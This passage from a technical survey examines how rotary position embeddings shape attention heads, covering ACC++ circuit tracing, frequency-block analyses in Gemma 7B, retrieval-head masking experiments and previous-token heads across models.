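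The rank and the eigenvalue counts are the same for practically every head of a given size, trained or random, so they can't distinguish one head from another. The directions a head reads and the product of its singular values differ between heads. W_QK gives both exactly for all offsets, but they don't determine which query direction the head matches with which key direction at a given offset.

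## Tracing circuits with one matrix per head in Pythia and Gemma 2

Circuit tracing tries to explain why a head attended from one token to another in a particular prompt. This requires knowing how the head paired query and key directions at the offset between those two tokens. A group at Boston University built a tracing method on singular vectors, first for GPT-2 small, which has no rotation, and then for two rotary models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The latest version decomposes only W_QK and applies the rotation to the tokens beforehand.

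### Signals that make a head attend

The group's main test case is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier heads and feed-forward layers mark the names, and later heads attend based on these marks. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, Franco and Crovella (2024) looked for these marks, which they call signals, in GPT-2 small and found that a few singular vectors of a head's matrix were often enough to describe a signal.

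Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this finding into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends strongly from one token to another, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace of the stream, such that the head would not have attended if those components hadn't written into that subspace.

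There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and softmax makes it hard to divide the credit for an attention weight. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster by Franco and Crovella, explains how ACC avoids both problems. ACC considers only subspaces spanned by the head's singular vectors. It replaces the softmax weight with relative attention, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens available to the query. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into one term per singular direction, and each term splits again into contributions from earlier components. ACC keeps the fewest directions whose terms add up to the total, then the fewest components.

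For rotary models, ACC decomposed a separate matrix M(Δ) for each offset Δ. A 15-token prompt has 15 offsets, so each head has up to 15 sets of singular vectors. A direction found at offset 3 may have no counterpart at offset 4.

### Moving the rotation into the tokens

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced these matrices with a single one per head. Their method, ACC++, relies on a pseudo-inverse identity. The pseudo-inverse W_Q⁺ maps a query to the shortest stream vector that would produce it. If the d_h rows of W_Q are linearly independent, applying W_Q to that vector recovers the query, so W_Q W_Q⁺ = I. The same holds for W_K. Franco and colleagues define their weight matrices as the transposes of these, so they call this assumption full column rank.

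Let the query token x be at position m and the key token y at position n, and define

A(m) = W_Q⁺ R(m) W_Q and B(n) = W_K⁺ R(n) W_K.

A(m) turns a stream vector into a query, rotates the query and takes the result back to the stream. If the head now applies W_Q to the transformed token, it gets

W_Q A(m)x = W_Q W_Q⁺ R(m) W_Q x = R(m) W_Q x,

which is the rotated query. In the same way, W_K B(n)y is the rotated key. Scoring the two transformed tokens with W_QK therefore gives

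(A(m)x)ᵀ W_QK (B(n)y) = (R(m) W_Q x)ᵀ (R(n) W_K y) = xᵀ M(m − n) y.

This is the head's true score at every offset, and only W_QK needs a singular value decomposition.

Pythia also adds a constant bias vector b_Q to each query before rotating it. Because b_Q = W_Q W_Q⁺ b_Q, adding W_Q⁺ b_Q to the token before applying A(m) has the same effect. The key bias can be handled the same way. ACC had dealt with biases by appending a 1 to every vector.

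The identity requires full-rank matrices in theory, and in practice their condition numbers must also be reasonably low. In Franco and colleagues' three main models, the condition numbers are all below 1,000. As a rule of thumb, a calculation with a condition number of 1,000 loses about three of the seven digits of 32-bit arithmetic, so the reconstructed scores should still be accurate enough for tracing.

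A(m) isn't an ordinary rotation of the stream, although *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes the construction as rotating first and projecting afterwards. A(0) is a projection that removes whatever doesn't affect the head's queries, and at other positions A(m) can stretch a vector by a factor as large as W_Q's condition number. In the earlier one-block head with the query (3x₁, x₂) and the key (3y₁, y₂), a quarter turn on the query side sends the token (1, 0) to (0, 3) and the token (0, 1) to (−1/3, 0). A token moves around an ellipse as its position increases.

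A(m) is linear, so ACC++ can transform the output of each earlier component separately, and the contributions still add up to the exact score. A single set of directions also makes keys easier to compare. Softmax weighs the attended key's score against the scores of keys at other offsets, and ACC++ can calculate how much the same query direction contributes to each score.

### Shifting the query and the key together

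The total score depends only on the offset, but the transformed tokens depend on the absolute positions m and n. This affects any attempt to divide the score among singular directions. The following argument follows from the identity, and Franco and colleagues don't discuss it.

Write W_QK as the sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over its singular directions. The score is then the sum of the terms

Tᵢ = σᵢ (uᵢᵀ A(m)x)(vᵢᵀ B(n)y).

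If both tokens move s places to the right while x and y stay the same, the two extra rotations cancel in the total, because R(m + s)ᵀR(n + s) = R(n − m). Within a single term, uᵢ and vᵢ stand between the two rotations and generally prevent them from cancelling.

In head coordinates, Tᵢ = (R(m)q)ᵀ Gᵢ (R(n)k), where q and k are the unrotated query and key and Gᵢ is a matrix of rank one. If the shift left the term unchanged for every q and k, Gᵢ would have to commute with R(s). R(s) would then map the range of Gᵢ, which is a line, onto itself. But a rotation maps no line onto itself if it turns every block by an angle that isn't a multiple of a half turn. So if all the head coordinates rotate, every term changes with absolute position for at least some queries and keys. Models such as Pythia leave some coordinates unrotated, and a term that lies wholly within those coordinates can be an exception.

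The one-block head shows how large the change can be. If θ = 1 and both tokens are (1, 0), the two terms are 9 cos m cos n and 9 sin m sin n, which sum to 9 cos(m − n). In each row below, the key is the token just before the query.

| Query position | Key position | First direction | Second direction | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
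| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

At positions 1 and 0, the first direction accounts for the entire score. One position later, it lowers the score, but the second direction raises it by more.

The same thing can happen in a whole model. If every token's position number goes up by 100, the rotary scores, stream vectors and output all stay the same, but ACC++ could still return a different circuit for the same computation. A component's total contribution over all the singular directions depends only on the offset, so the shift doesn't change it. But ACC++ selects pairs of a component and a direction, so a component can still enter or leave the circuit when its total is redistributed among the directions.

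One remedy is to count positions from the query, so that the query is at 0 and the key is at −Δ. The identity holds for any origin, and with this one each term depends only on Δ. However, how the score is divided among directions is still a matter of convention. At rotation angle φ, the score of the one-block head includes 3 sin φ x₁y₂, which belongs to the first direction if only the key is rotated and to the second if only the query is. Decomposing M(Δ) itself, as ACC did, avoids this choice but again gives a different set of directions for each offset.

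How much this matters in a trained head depends on which blocks the head uses and how long the prompt is. The indirect-object prompts are short, often around 15 tokens. The slow blocks barely turn over that distance, so the terms they carry should barely change, but terms in the fastest blocks can change as much as in the table.

### Smaller circuits

ACC++ differs from ACC in two other ways. It treats each combination of one component and one direction as a candidate signal, whereas ACC chose components and directions separately. It also uses the actual softmax weight instead of relative attention. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, which add up each candidate's effect on the weight as all the scores grow from zero to their true values. It then removes candidates, starting with the highest ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object prompts,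 the threshold was 2.5 times the weight a token would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

The method starts at the components that directly affect the answer, finds the signals behind each attention decision, and works backwards. It needs a single run of the model on the prompt. The resulting circuits are much smaller than ACC's. These are Franco and colleagues' average sizes for indirect object identification:

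| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The smaller circuits did about as well as ACC's when compared with reference circuits from earlier work. Most of the signals used only one singular direction. Removing selected signals from the residual stream changed task performance far more than removing random ones, even though it barely changed the stream vectors.

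The single matrix probably isn't the main reason the circuits shrank. GPT-2 small has no rotation, so it already had only one matrix per head, and its circuits still lost 59 per cent of their nodes. Pythia's lost 38 per cent and Gemma's 87 per cent. Franco and colleagues changed the candidates, the scoring and the treatment of rotation together and give no figures for each change alone. They present the single matrix as a technical simplification and credit the cleaner circuits to the other two changes.

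### Do circuits differ by wording or by position?

The shift argument applies more directly to another of their results. Franco and colleagues wrote indirect-object prompts in 15 wordings, each with the two names in both orders, and traced the circuits for the prompts that the model completed correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges labelled with singular directions and grouped circuits whose sets overlapped. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, Pythia's fell into smaller groups that followed the wording, and Gemma's groups matched neither closely.

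Franco and colleagues conclude that Pythia is sensitive to surface wording. However, changing the wording often moves the names, while prompts that share a wording have them in almost the same positions. A Pythia head could therefore do the same thing in two wordings but receive different direction labels. The groups also became more distinct as the description of a circuit went from components to edges to labelled edges. This would happen whether the labels carry real information about the wording or partly reflect position.

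Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma rotates all of its head coordinates and Pythia only a quarter of them, yet Pythia's circuits are the ones that vary with the wording. The text itself may also explain one of the differences between wordings. The phrase "commuting to the station" adds a second "to" to the prompt, and in that wording Pythia uses an extra head's attention on the later "to", which apparently marks it as the one that introduces the recipient. Repeating the traces with positions counted from the query would show how much of the grouping remains.

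### How many signals have a readable meaning?

Franco and colleagues also tested whether the signals could be described in words. They took every signal from the circuits of 100 prompts, which gave between 13,406 and 22,223 signals per model. For each signal, they paired the direction on one side of the attention score with its best match on the other side. They then searched 32-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, for the token pairs that scored highest on both directions. They had a language model write a short description based on 40 of these examples, and had another judge whether the description fitted 20 of the best examples and 20 random ones.

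| Model | Signals counted as interpretable | Judge's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 |

A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the top examples than for the random ones, after a correction for the number of tests. This is a low bar, as the accuracies show. Guessing would score 0.50, and features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a model's concepts, scored 0.76 in earlier work with the same kind of test.

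The two rotary models have the lower percentages, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of rotation. Gemma is more than ten times the size of either of the other two models. GPT-2 and Pythia have biases on their queries and keys, and Gemma doesn't. The three models were also trained on different text.

Rotation could still make signals harder to describe. For rotary heads, Franco and colleagues define the paired directions in the space of transformed tokens, where the same stream vector gives different values at positions 5 and 25 of a passage. Each direction therefore mixes content and position. A search that applies the transformation could miss examples with the right content if they occur at unsuitable positions. The describing model is, however, instructed to consider where the marked tokens are in the passage.

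### Singular vectors and features in a toy model

ACC++ is useful only if the singular vectors of W_QK correspond to something the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small artificial model whose features, the directions that stand for individual concepts, are known. The basic model has 20 features in a 10-dimensional stream, and each token is a sum of randomly chosen features. Training pushes the model to keep the features recoverable from the sum, and pushes one attention head to attend when the query contains a certain feature and the key contains its partner.

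Without rotation, the singular vectors of the trained W_QK align with these pairs of features, and the pair with the strongest effect on attention has the largest singular value. Franco and colleagues also prove that for a single pair, if the features are spread evenly in all directions, training to the optimum gives a rank-one W_QK with the two features as its singular vectors. The proof assumes that the head uses the same matrix at all positions.

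An appendix adds rotation. The context has 16 positions, and the head has five frequency blocks, which turn by about 1, 0.398, 0.158, 0.063 and 0.025 radians per token. Three pairs of features have target scores of 24, 18 and 15 at every distance Δ. A fourth pair has a target of 21 cos(0.398Δ), which oscillates at the same frequency as the second block. The head computes its scores with rotation, but the singular vectors come from M(0). They aligned strongly with the three position-independent pairs and also aligned with the fourth.

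The head had separated the feature pairs by rotation speed, with the fourth pair in the second block and the position-independent pairs in the three slowest blocks. All three slow blocks do rotate, however. The one that turns by 0.158 radians per token reaches a quarter turn after ten tokens, so a pair stored only in that block could not keep a constant score across the context.

This arrangement helps explain why M(0) works so well in the experiment. When a block holds a single pair, with query direction u and key direction v, its contribution to M(Δ) is a multiple of uvᵀ at every offset, and rotation changes only the multiple. With four pairs and five blocks, each pair can have its own block. If two pairs share a block, rotation can mix them, as it does in the one-block head.

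Choosing a cosine target for the fourth pair also favours M(0), the sum of the cosine parts, because a cosine peaks at offset zero. If the target had been 21 sin(0.398Δ), the head could have matched it exactly with the sine part of the same block, and the pair would have contributed nothing to M(0).

Franco and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They varied the number of features, head dimension, context length and random seed in the model without rotation, but reported one configuration with rotation.

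They also looked for indirect signs of alignment in Pythia-160M, where the true features are unknown. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's relative attention. For twelve heads on one indirect-object prompt, one to four singular vectors were typically enough by the end of training. The effect disappeared when they replaced the singular vectors with random directions and kept the singular values the same. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, which is another reason not to truncate W_QK by singular value alone. The paper doesn't say whether these decompositions used W_QK on ordinary tokens, W_QK on transformed tokens or a separate M(Δ) for each offset. If they used W_QK on ordinary tokens, the terms would add up to the score at offset zero, but most of the twelve heads were attending to tokens several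 places back.

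## Splitting heads by frequency: Gemma 7B and retrieval heads

Because a rotary head's score is a sum of cosine waves, one from each frequency block, researchers can also analyze a head block by block. This avoids the arbitrary choices involved in dividing a score among singular directions. For a fixed query and key, a block's term is

|q| |k| cos(Δθ − φ),

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the block's query and key, and φ is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. The term peaks when Δθ equals φ.

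### The hand-built previous-token head, block by block

In Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, a constant component of the residual stream gives every token the same key. The query weights are the key weights turned back by one position and scaled:

W_Q = α R(−1) W_K,

which makes φ equal to θ in every block, so all the terms peak together at offset 1. The score is α times the sum of cos((Δ − 1)θ) over the blocks, a distance kernel that is the same for any text. Without the sine parts, it would peak at offset 0 instead.

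With 32 blocks, the previous token's attention score exceeds the current token's by 1.08α. The fastest block contributes 0.46α of this difference and the four fastest together contribute 0.97α, while the slower half of the blocks contributes about a ten-thousandth of it. Wendler plots the attention pattern for α = 1, 10 and 100, and says that real previous-token heads usually look like the α = 100 plot.

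W_Q and W_K have rank one in this construction, because each reads a single direction. Wendler suggests searching trained models for heads with this property, but had not run the search. A search for matrices of exactly rank one would find nothing in Pythia-160M or Gemma-2 2B, where W_Q and W_K have full rank. A looser search for one dominant singular value could also miss heads, because a large enough constant component of the stream can dominate the scores even when W_Q and W_K read many other directions.

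### Why content matching needs slow blocks

Suppose instead that a head should give a matching token a high score at any distance. A block's term is positive for half of each full turn and negative for the other half, whatever the query and key. In the fastest block, the term's average over 1,000 consecutive offsets is at most 0.2 per cent of its amplitude. Such a block can raise a matching token's score at particular distances, but not at all of them.

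For the term to stay positive, the block must rotate less than half a turn over the whole context. In a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000 and a context of 8,000 tokens, only the nine slowest of the 64 blocks meet this condition. Wendler calls this a bottleneck because the head can use only a small fraction of its dimensions to match content regardless of distance.

Wendler also built a content head by hand. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the last token's query matched a vector that all 999 earlier tokens carried, so an ideal content head would attend to them equally. Attention was far from even when the head used all the coordinates, but nearly even when it used only the slowest-rotating ones. Recent tokens still received slightly more attention because even the slowest block rotates a little.

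### Fast and slow blocks in Gemma 7B

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues looked for this division between fast and slow blocks in Gemma 7B, a Google model with 16 heads per layer and 128 blocks per head (*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, 2024). They ran ten Shakespeare quotations through the model and recorded the average length of the queries and keys in each block. These lengths measure activations, so they depend on the text as well as the weights.

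In every layer, the slow blocks had the longest queries and keys on average. In the fast blocks, queries and keys had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, although its base is 500,000 and Gemma's is 10,000. The bands of long queries and keys began at similar speeds in the two models, about 0.0003 radians per token in Llama and 0.0006 in Gemma.

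Two heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for their use of fast blocks. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends from each token to the previous one. A head in the last layer that attends from each token to itself also relies on fast blocks. Barbero and colleagues found that strong use of the fastest blocks consistently indicated a positional head. They also proved that a single head without rotation or any other position signal can't produce either attention pattern, because it gives two copies of the same token equal scores.

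Barbero and colleagues checked how closely Gemma's heads follow the hand-built design by comparing each score with the maximum that perfect alignment would give, which is the product of the full query's and key's lengths. For six tokens of an example text, head 5's score for the token itself was between 70 and 81 per cent of this maximum. Head 8's score for the previous token was only 18 to 45 per cent of the maximum, though still far above its score for the current token. They call the learned construction strikingly similar to their own, which resembles Wendler's. The scores support this claim better for head 5 than for head 8. A previous-token head has to learn the backward turn in each block, and it gains little from doing so in the slow blocks.

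Other heads combine the two uses. One attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that begins every text. It appears to use fast blocks to find the previous token. Its attention to the marker comes mainly from a slow block, the 119th of 128.

### How far can a slow block turn?

The 119th block turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues give its typical vectors. For ordinary tokens, the query is about (−4.1, 11.3) and the key about (11.2, −3.5). The marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3). Putting these into the formula for a block's score gives the following values, before division by the square root of the head dimension:

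| Offset | Score for the opening marker | Score for an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −85 |
| 4,000 | 34 | −140 |
| 8,000 | 21 | −106 |
| 12,000 | −5 | −4 |
| 16,000 | −28 | 101 |

Barbero and colleagues report only the values at offset zero. The rest of the table shows that the block favors the marker throughout the context length Gemma was built for, with the largest gap near the middle. The preference disappears by 12,000 tokens and reverses by 16,000.

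The sine part accounts for this stability. If the block had only its cosine part, both scores would be close to zero at 8,000 tokens. With the sine part, the block reaches its peak halfway through the context. Reading M(0) would correctly identify what the block favors, but not how long the preference lasts.

Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for heads with a single block. If the text is long enough, no such head can keep nearly all of its attention on a target token in every arrangement of the tokens. The rotation eventually comes close to every possible angle, so some arrangement gives another token a higher score. The theorem doesn't cover heads with several blocks, and it may require a text longer than any the model will process. They consider it relevant because the bands they saw were often concentrated in a single frequency. They then trained models in which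 the slowest blocks don't rotate.

### Positional and symbolic scores

The Gemma 7B study examined a few heads closely, while Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, evaluated every head in several smaller models. They define a head as acting positionally on an input if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the attention score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each token keeps its score when it moves. The definitions apply to one input at a time, so the same head can act differently on another text.

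A head can be both positional and symbolic only if all the earlier tokens have the same score. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Each definition requires certain changes in score to be zero, and the average square of those changes measures how far a head is from meeting the definition. The variance of the scores is at most the sum of the two averages, so a head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic must attend almost evenly to the earlier tokens.

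To measure the two behaviours, they divide a prompt into segments and swap two of them. Let v be the average attention weights at the two places before the swap, and v′ the weights there afterwards. The positional score is the cosine similarity between v′ and v, and the symbolic score is the same similarity after the two entries of v are exchanged. Both scores are averaged over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between segments whose attention differs most.

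For example, suppose v is (0.9, 0.1). If the weights stay in place after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. If v is (0.6, 0.4) instead, the scores are 1 and 0.92. A high score of either kind is therefore weak evidence for that behaviour unless the other score is clearly lower.

The prompts listed 256 people and their favourite colours and then asked for one person's colour. Urrutia and colleagues swapped nine evenly spaced entries. Across the 208 heads of Gemma-2 2B, the two scores were negatively correlated. Early layers tended to be more positional and later ones more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first person on the list, but the balance gradually reversed as the questions moved towards the last person.

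They then scored each frequency block as if it were a complete head, applying the softmax to its attention scores alone. In heads throughout the model, the slow blocks were mainly symbolic and the moderately fast ones were mainly positional. The fastest blocks often scored high on both. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models showed similar patterns.

Part of this result follows from the rotation. A block that rotates very little can't make a token's score depend much on position, so a slow block will almost always look symbolic. We learn more about training from the positional blocks, because their keys must be similar for different tokens. Urrutia and colleagues plotted the vectors of a positional block in one head and found that the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, much as in the hand-built previous-token head.

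The high scores of the fastest blocks may come more from averaging over entries than from the heads. An entry such as "Alice likes the color Red" takes about six tokens with its line break, and the fastest block completes a turn in just over six, so averaging over an entry smooths out most of that block's pattern even if its attention to individual tokens is uneven. The test also covers only the list, so it can't detect a head that attends to the token just before the end of the question.

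In a smaller experiment, Urrutia and colleagues tested how frequency affects performance by training one-layer models, each with one head and one frequency block, on sequences of 33 tokens. One task was to return the symbol at a given position, and the other was to return the number paired with a given symbol. Models whose block turned too slowly failed the position task, while faster rotation harmed performance on the symbol task. No block completed more than one turn over the sequence, so "faster" here is relative to the length of the text. They also prove that two blocks are enough for a third task, finding the latest occurrence of a symbol, if one block matches the symbol without rotating and the other turns slowly enough to favour the later occurrence.

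### Reading block use from the weights

All these measurements require running the model. A weight-only analysis would have to identify which blocks matter from W_Q and W_K. Wendler proposed looking for content heads whose weights are concentrated in the slow rows.

An early attempt, *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us* (Chen and Yan, 2024), used the angle between the two weight vectors that produce a block's coordinates, such as a and b for the query, rather than their sizes. If a and b are parallel, the query lies on the same line in the block's plane for every input. If the keys are also confined to a line, φ has only two possible values, half a turn apart, so the block's preferred distances hardly depend on content. If a and b are orthogonal, the query's direction can vary with the input. Chen and Yan associate parallel pairs with basic syntax and orthogonal pairs with higher-level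 information. They also found that fine-tuning mainly changes nearly orthogonal pairs.

However, the angle between the two query vectors, a and b, can change without changing any of the head's scores. Suppose a and b are orthogonal, with lengths 3 and 1. Turning the block's query and key coordinates by 45 degrees reduces the angle to 37 degrees. Parallel vectors stay parallel under every such turn, and orthogonal vectors of equal length stay orthogonal, but for any other pair the angle depends on the turn. The ratio of the two singular values of the matrix with rows a and b would be a safer measure, because the singular values don't depend on the choice of axes.

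*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) examines weight size and proposes that heads that attend over long distances leave their fast coordinates largely unused. In a toy model that had to retrieve a value with a query, training with rotation made the fast coordinates small. Removing them had little effect on the loss, while removing the slow ones raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without rotation.

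They then plotted the L1 norm of each row of W_Q, the sum of its entries' absolute values, in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models, the norm rose on average from the fast coordinates to the slow ones. This fits their hypothesis, but a row's norm in W_Q means little without the matching rows of W_K.

A more direct test masked coordinates in retrieval heads, the small group of heads that fetch information from far back in the text. The models answered questions using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, over three positions of that document:

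| Model | No mask | Fastest 32 coordinates | Slowest 16 | Slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

Masking the fastest quarter of each head's coordinates made little difference. In Llama and OLMo, masking the slowest 16 did almost no harm when the answer was in the last document, right before the question, so the damage depended on distance. In Qwen, the same masking cut accuracy to about 20 per cent wherever the answer was.

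### Weight size against frequency in retrieval heads

In these models, the slow coordinates also tend to have larger query weights, so the masking results don't show whether slow rotation or large weights identify the important coordinates. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, separated the two. The task was to find a random five-character passphrase in a long passage from a book. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if, in more than a tenth of the samples, its strongest attention fell on the passphrase sentence just before the model answered.

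These heads were necessary for the task. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off all 87 of them reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 reduced accuracy to 0.58.

Weight size did not consistently identify retrieval heads. Bayram compared the average L1 norm of the W_Q rows in retrieval heads and other heads. The norms were 0.50 standard deviations larger in OLMo's retrieval heads and 0.49 standard deviations smaller in Qwen's. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant difference once the test accounted for heads in the same layer being related.

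For the main comparison, Bayram set 16 of the 128 coordinates to zero in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads, with texts of 4,096 tokens:

| Coordinates removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 16 with the largest query weights | 1.00 |
| 16 with the smallest query weights | 0.985 |
| 16 at random | 1.00 |
| 16 fastest | 1.00 |
| 16 slowest | 0.885 |
| 16 slowest, in other heads of the same layers | 1.00 |

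Frequency was the better predictor. The gap widened when Bayram removed 32 coordinates per head. Accuracy was 0.175 after removing the slowest 32 and 0.98 after removing a random 32. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing only the slowest 16 lowered accuracy to 0.31, averaged over three runs, while removing the fastest, random or largest-weight coordinates again made little difference. In a single run with 8,192 tokens, accuracy without the slowest 16 was 0.22.

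Removing slow coordinates from half of the detected heads also reduced accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B. In Mistral, making the same change to other heads initially reduced accuracy more, which suggested that the detection method had missed important heads. A stricter method identified retrieval heads based on attention while the model was producing the passphrase. Changing these heads then reduced accuracy to zero, while changing other heads had no effect. The size of the drop varied with the choice of heads, so Bayram draws conclusions only about the direction of the effect.

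The comparison was not quite even, because the 16 slowest coordinates make up eight complete blocks, while 16 random coordinates contain only about one complete block on average. Ranking by weight size can also pick one coordinate of a block without its partner. The 16 fastest coordinates also make up eight complete blocks, so the contrast between fast and slow is sound. A better test of weight size would rank whole blocks by a measure that combines W_Q and W_K.

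Even that measure might fail, because a large contribution to the scores doesn't necessarily affect attention. In Gemma's apostrophe head, the 119th block greatly lowers the score of every ordinary token. This affects how the head divides attention between those tokens and the opening marker, but has much less effect on how it divides attention among the ordinary tokens.

### Finding the slow coordinates

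The comparison also depends on the order in which a model stores its coordinates. The four models in which Bayram first searched for retrieval heads all pair the first half of a head's coordinates with the second half. In a head with 128 coordinates, the eight slowest blocks are coordinates 57 to 64 and 121 to 128, and the eight fastest are 1 to 8 and 65 to 72, so the adjacent coordinates 64 and 65 fall in opposite groups.

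The last 16 coordinates in storage order, 113 to 128, include only one coordinate from each of the 16 slowest blocks. Removing these coordinates leaves the other one in each block, which still rotates and contributes to the score. Storage order also complicates plots of weight size, because the rotation speeds run from fast to slow twice. If the weights grow towards the slow end, the plot rises, drops sharply in the middle and rises again.

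Chiang and Yogatama mention in a footnote that models reorder the coordinates, and say that they assume an order from fast to slow. Bayram lists sorting by frequency as an improvement on Chiang and Yogatama's work, so Chiang and Yogatama's masks may have followed the storage order. If so, the masks would have cut blocks in half, but their main contrast would probably still hold, since the first coordinates in storage belong to fast blocks and the last ones to slow blocks.

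### Removing a block or stopping its rotation

Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on slow blocks because they encode long-range position. Setting a block to zero can't establish this, because it removes the block's content matching as well as its rotation. The slow blocks could instead matter because they carry content with little interference from position, as Wendler and Barbero et al. suggest.

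Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, measured the two effects separately. For each block of each head, they either deleted the block's term or kept it but stopped the rotation, so the term had its offset-zero value at every distance. They measured how much the head's attention changed on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

In Qwen3-4B, heads that strongly favoured relevant passages depended on the slowest blocks. Deleting those blocks changed attention substantially, but stopping their rotation generally changed it much less. This supports the view that retrieval heads use slow blocks mainly for content. Other heads depended more on a band of moderately slow blocks and on the faster blocks, and the rotation of those blocks mattered. Many heads showed both patterns, so dividing them into positional heads and content heads would be too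 simple.

The band's position depends on the length of the training texts. Shi and colleagues trained small models with 32 blocks per head on sequences of 2,048 tokens. With base 10,000, the band was at blocks 21 and 22, counting from zero, and with base 1,000,000 it was at blocks 14 and 15. All of these blocks complete a turn in roughly 2,650 to 4,100 tokens. Doubling the training length moved the band to a block that completes a turn in about 6,300 tokens.

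Stopping the rotation of the two band blocks in the first of these models reduced average accuracy on six retrieval tasks from 27.7 to 21.6 per cent, while accuracy on commonsense questions stayed almost the same. Shi and colleagues also stopped the rotation of nine other pairs of neighbouring blocks, one pair at a time, and none of these changes reduced retrieval accuracy as much.

In Gemma 7B, the measured dependence on rotation was strongest around blocks 110 to 120. The block that favours the opening marker in the apostrophe head lies in this range. Its score for ordinary tokens falls from −85 at offset zero to −140 at 4,000 tokens, so even a block that mainly distinguishes contents can depend considerably on its rotation.

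## Previous-token heads compared across seven models

The large models in these block-by-block studies all use rotary embeddings, so the studies can't show which features of a head come from rotation and which that kind of head has in any transformer. Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* compares previous-token heads under three position schemes. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B use learned position vectors, BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi's distance penalties, and Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B use rotary embeddings.

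Li identifies the previous-token heads by running the models. A head's previous-token score is the average attention that tokens in a sample text give to the token just before them, as in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Li then compares properties of these heads computed from the weights alone.

### Measuring direction with eigenvalues

For each head, Li computes the eigenvalues λ of W_QK, which in the rotary models is M(0), and takes the ratio

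D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|,

where Im λ is an eigenvalue's imaginary part. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so its D is 0. An antisymmetric matrix has only imaginary ones, so its D is 1. Most matrices lie in between and have some complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs. The pair 3 + 4i and 3 − 4i, for instance, adds 8 to the top of the ratio and 10 to the bottom. Li calls D a measure of directionality, a word that Saponati and colleagues use for something else, the presence of a few unusually large columns.

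Random matrices also have a high D, so a high value doesn't show that training gave a head any special structure. If eigenvalues were spread evenly over all directions in the complex plane, D would be 2/π, or about 0.64. Li built a baseline for GPT-2 by keeping each head's singular values and choosing its singular directions at random, which gave a D of 0.61.

Li compares D with a simpler measure, the size of the antisymmetric part T relative to the whole matrix, ‖T‖/‖M‖. This equals the square root of one minus O'Desky's symmetric energy, so O'Desky's random average of about one half agrees with Li's random baseline of 0.707. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, made a related comparison in 1,776 heads from five models by splitting each head's table of scores on real text into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The antisymmetric part was larger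 in only 17 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads. They didn't sort the heads by function, so their figures don't show whether previous-token heads differ from the rest.

### The five strongest heads in each model

Li took the five heads with the highest previous-token scores in each model and looked up where their D values ranked among all the heads of that model. The last column gives the median of the five ranks, from 0 for the lowest D to 1 for the highest:

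| Model | Position scheme | Head dimension | Median rank of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 64 | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 64 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 128 | 0.14 |
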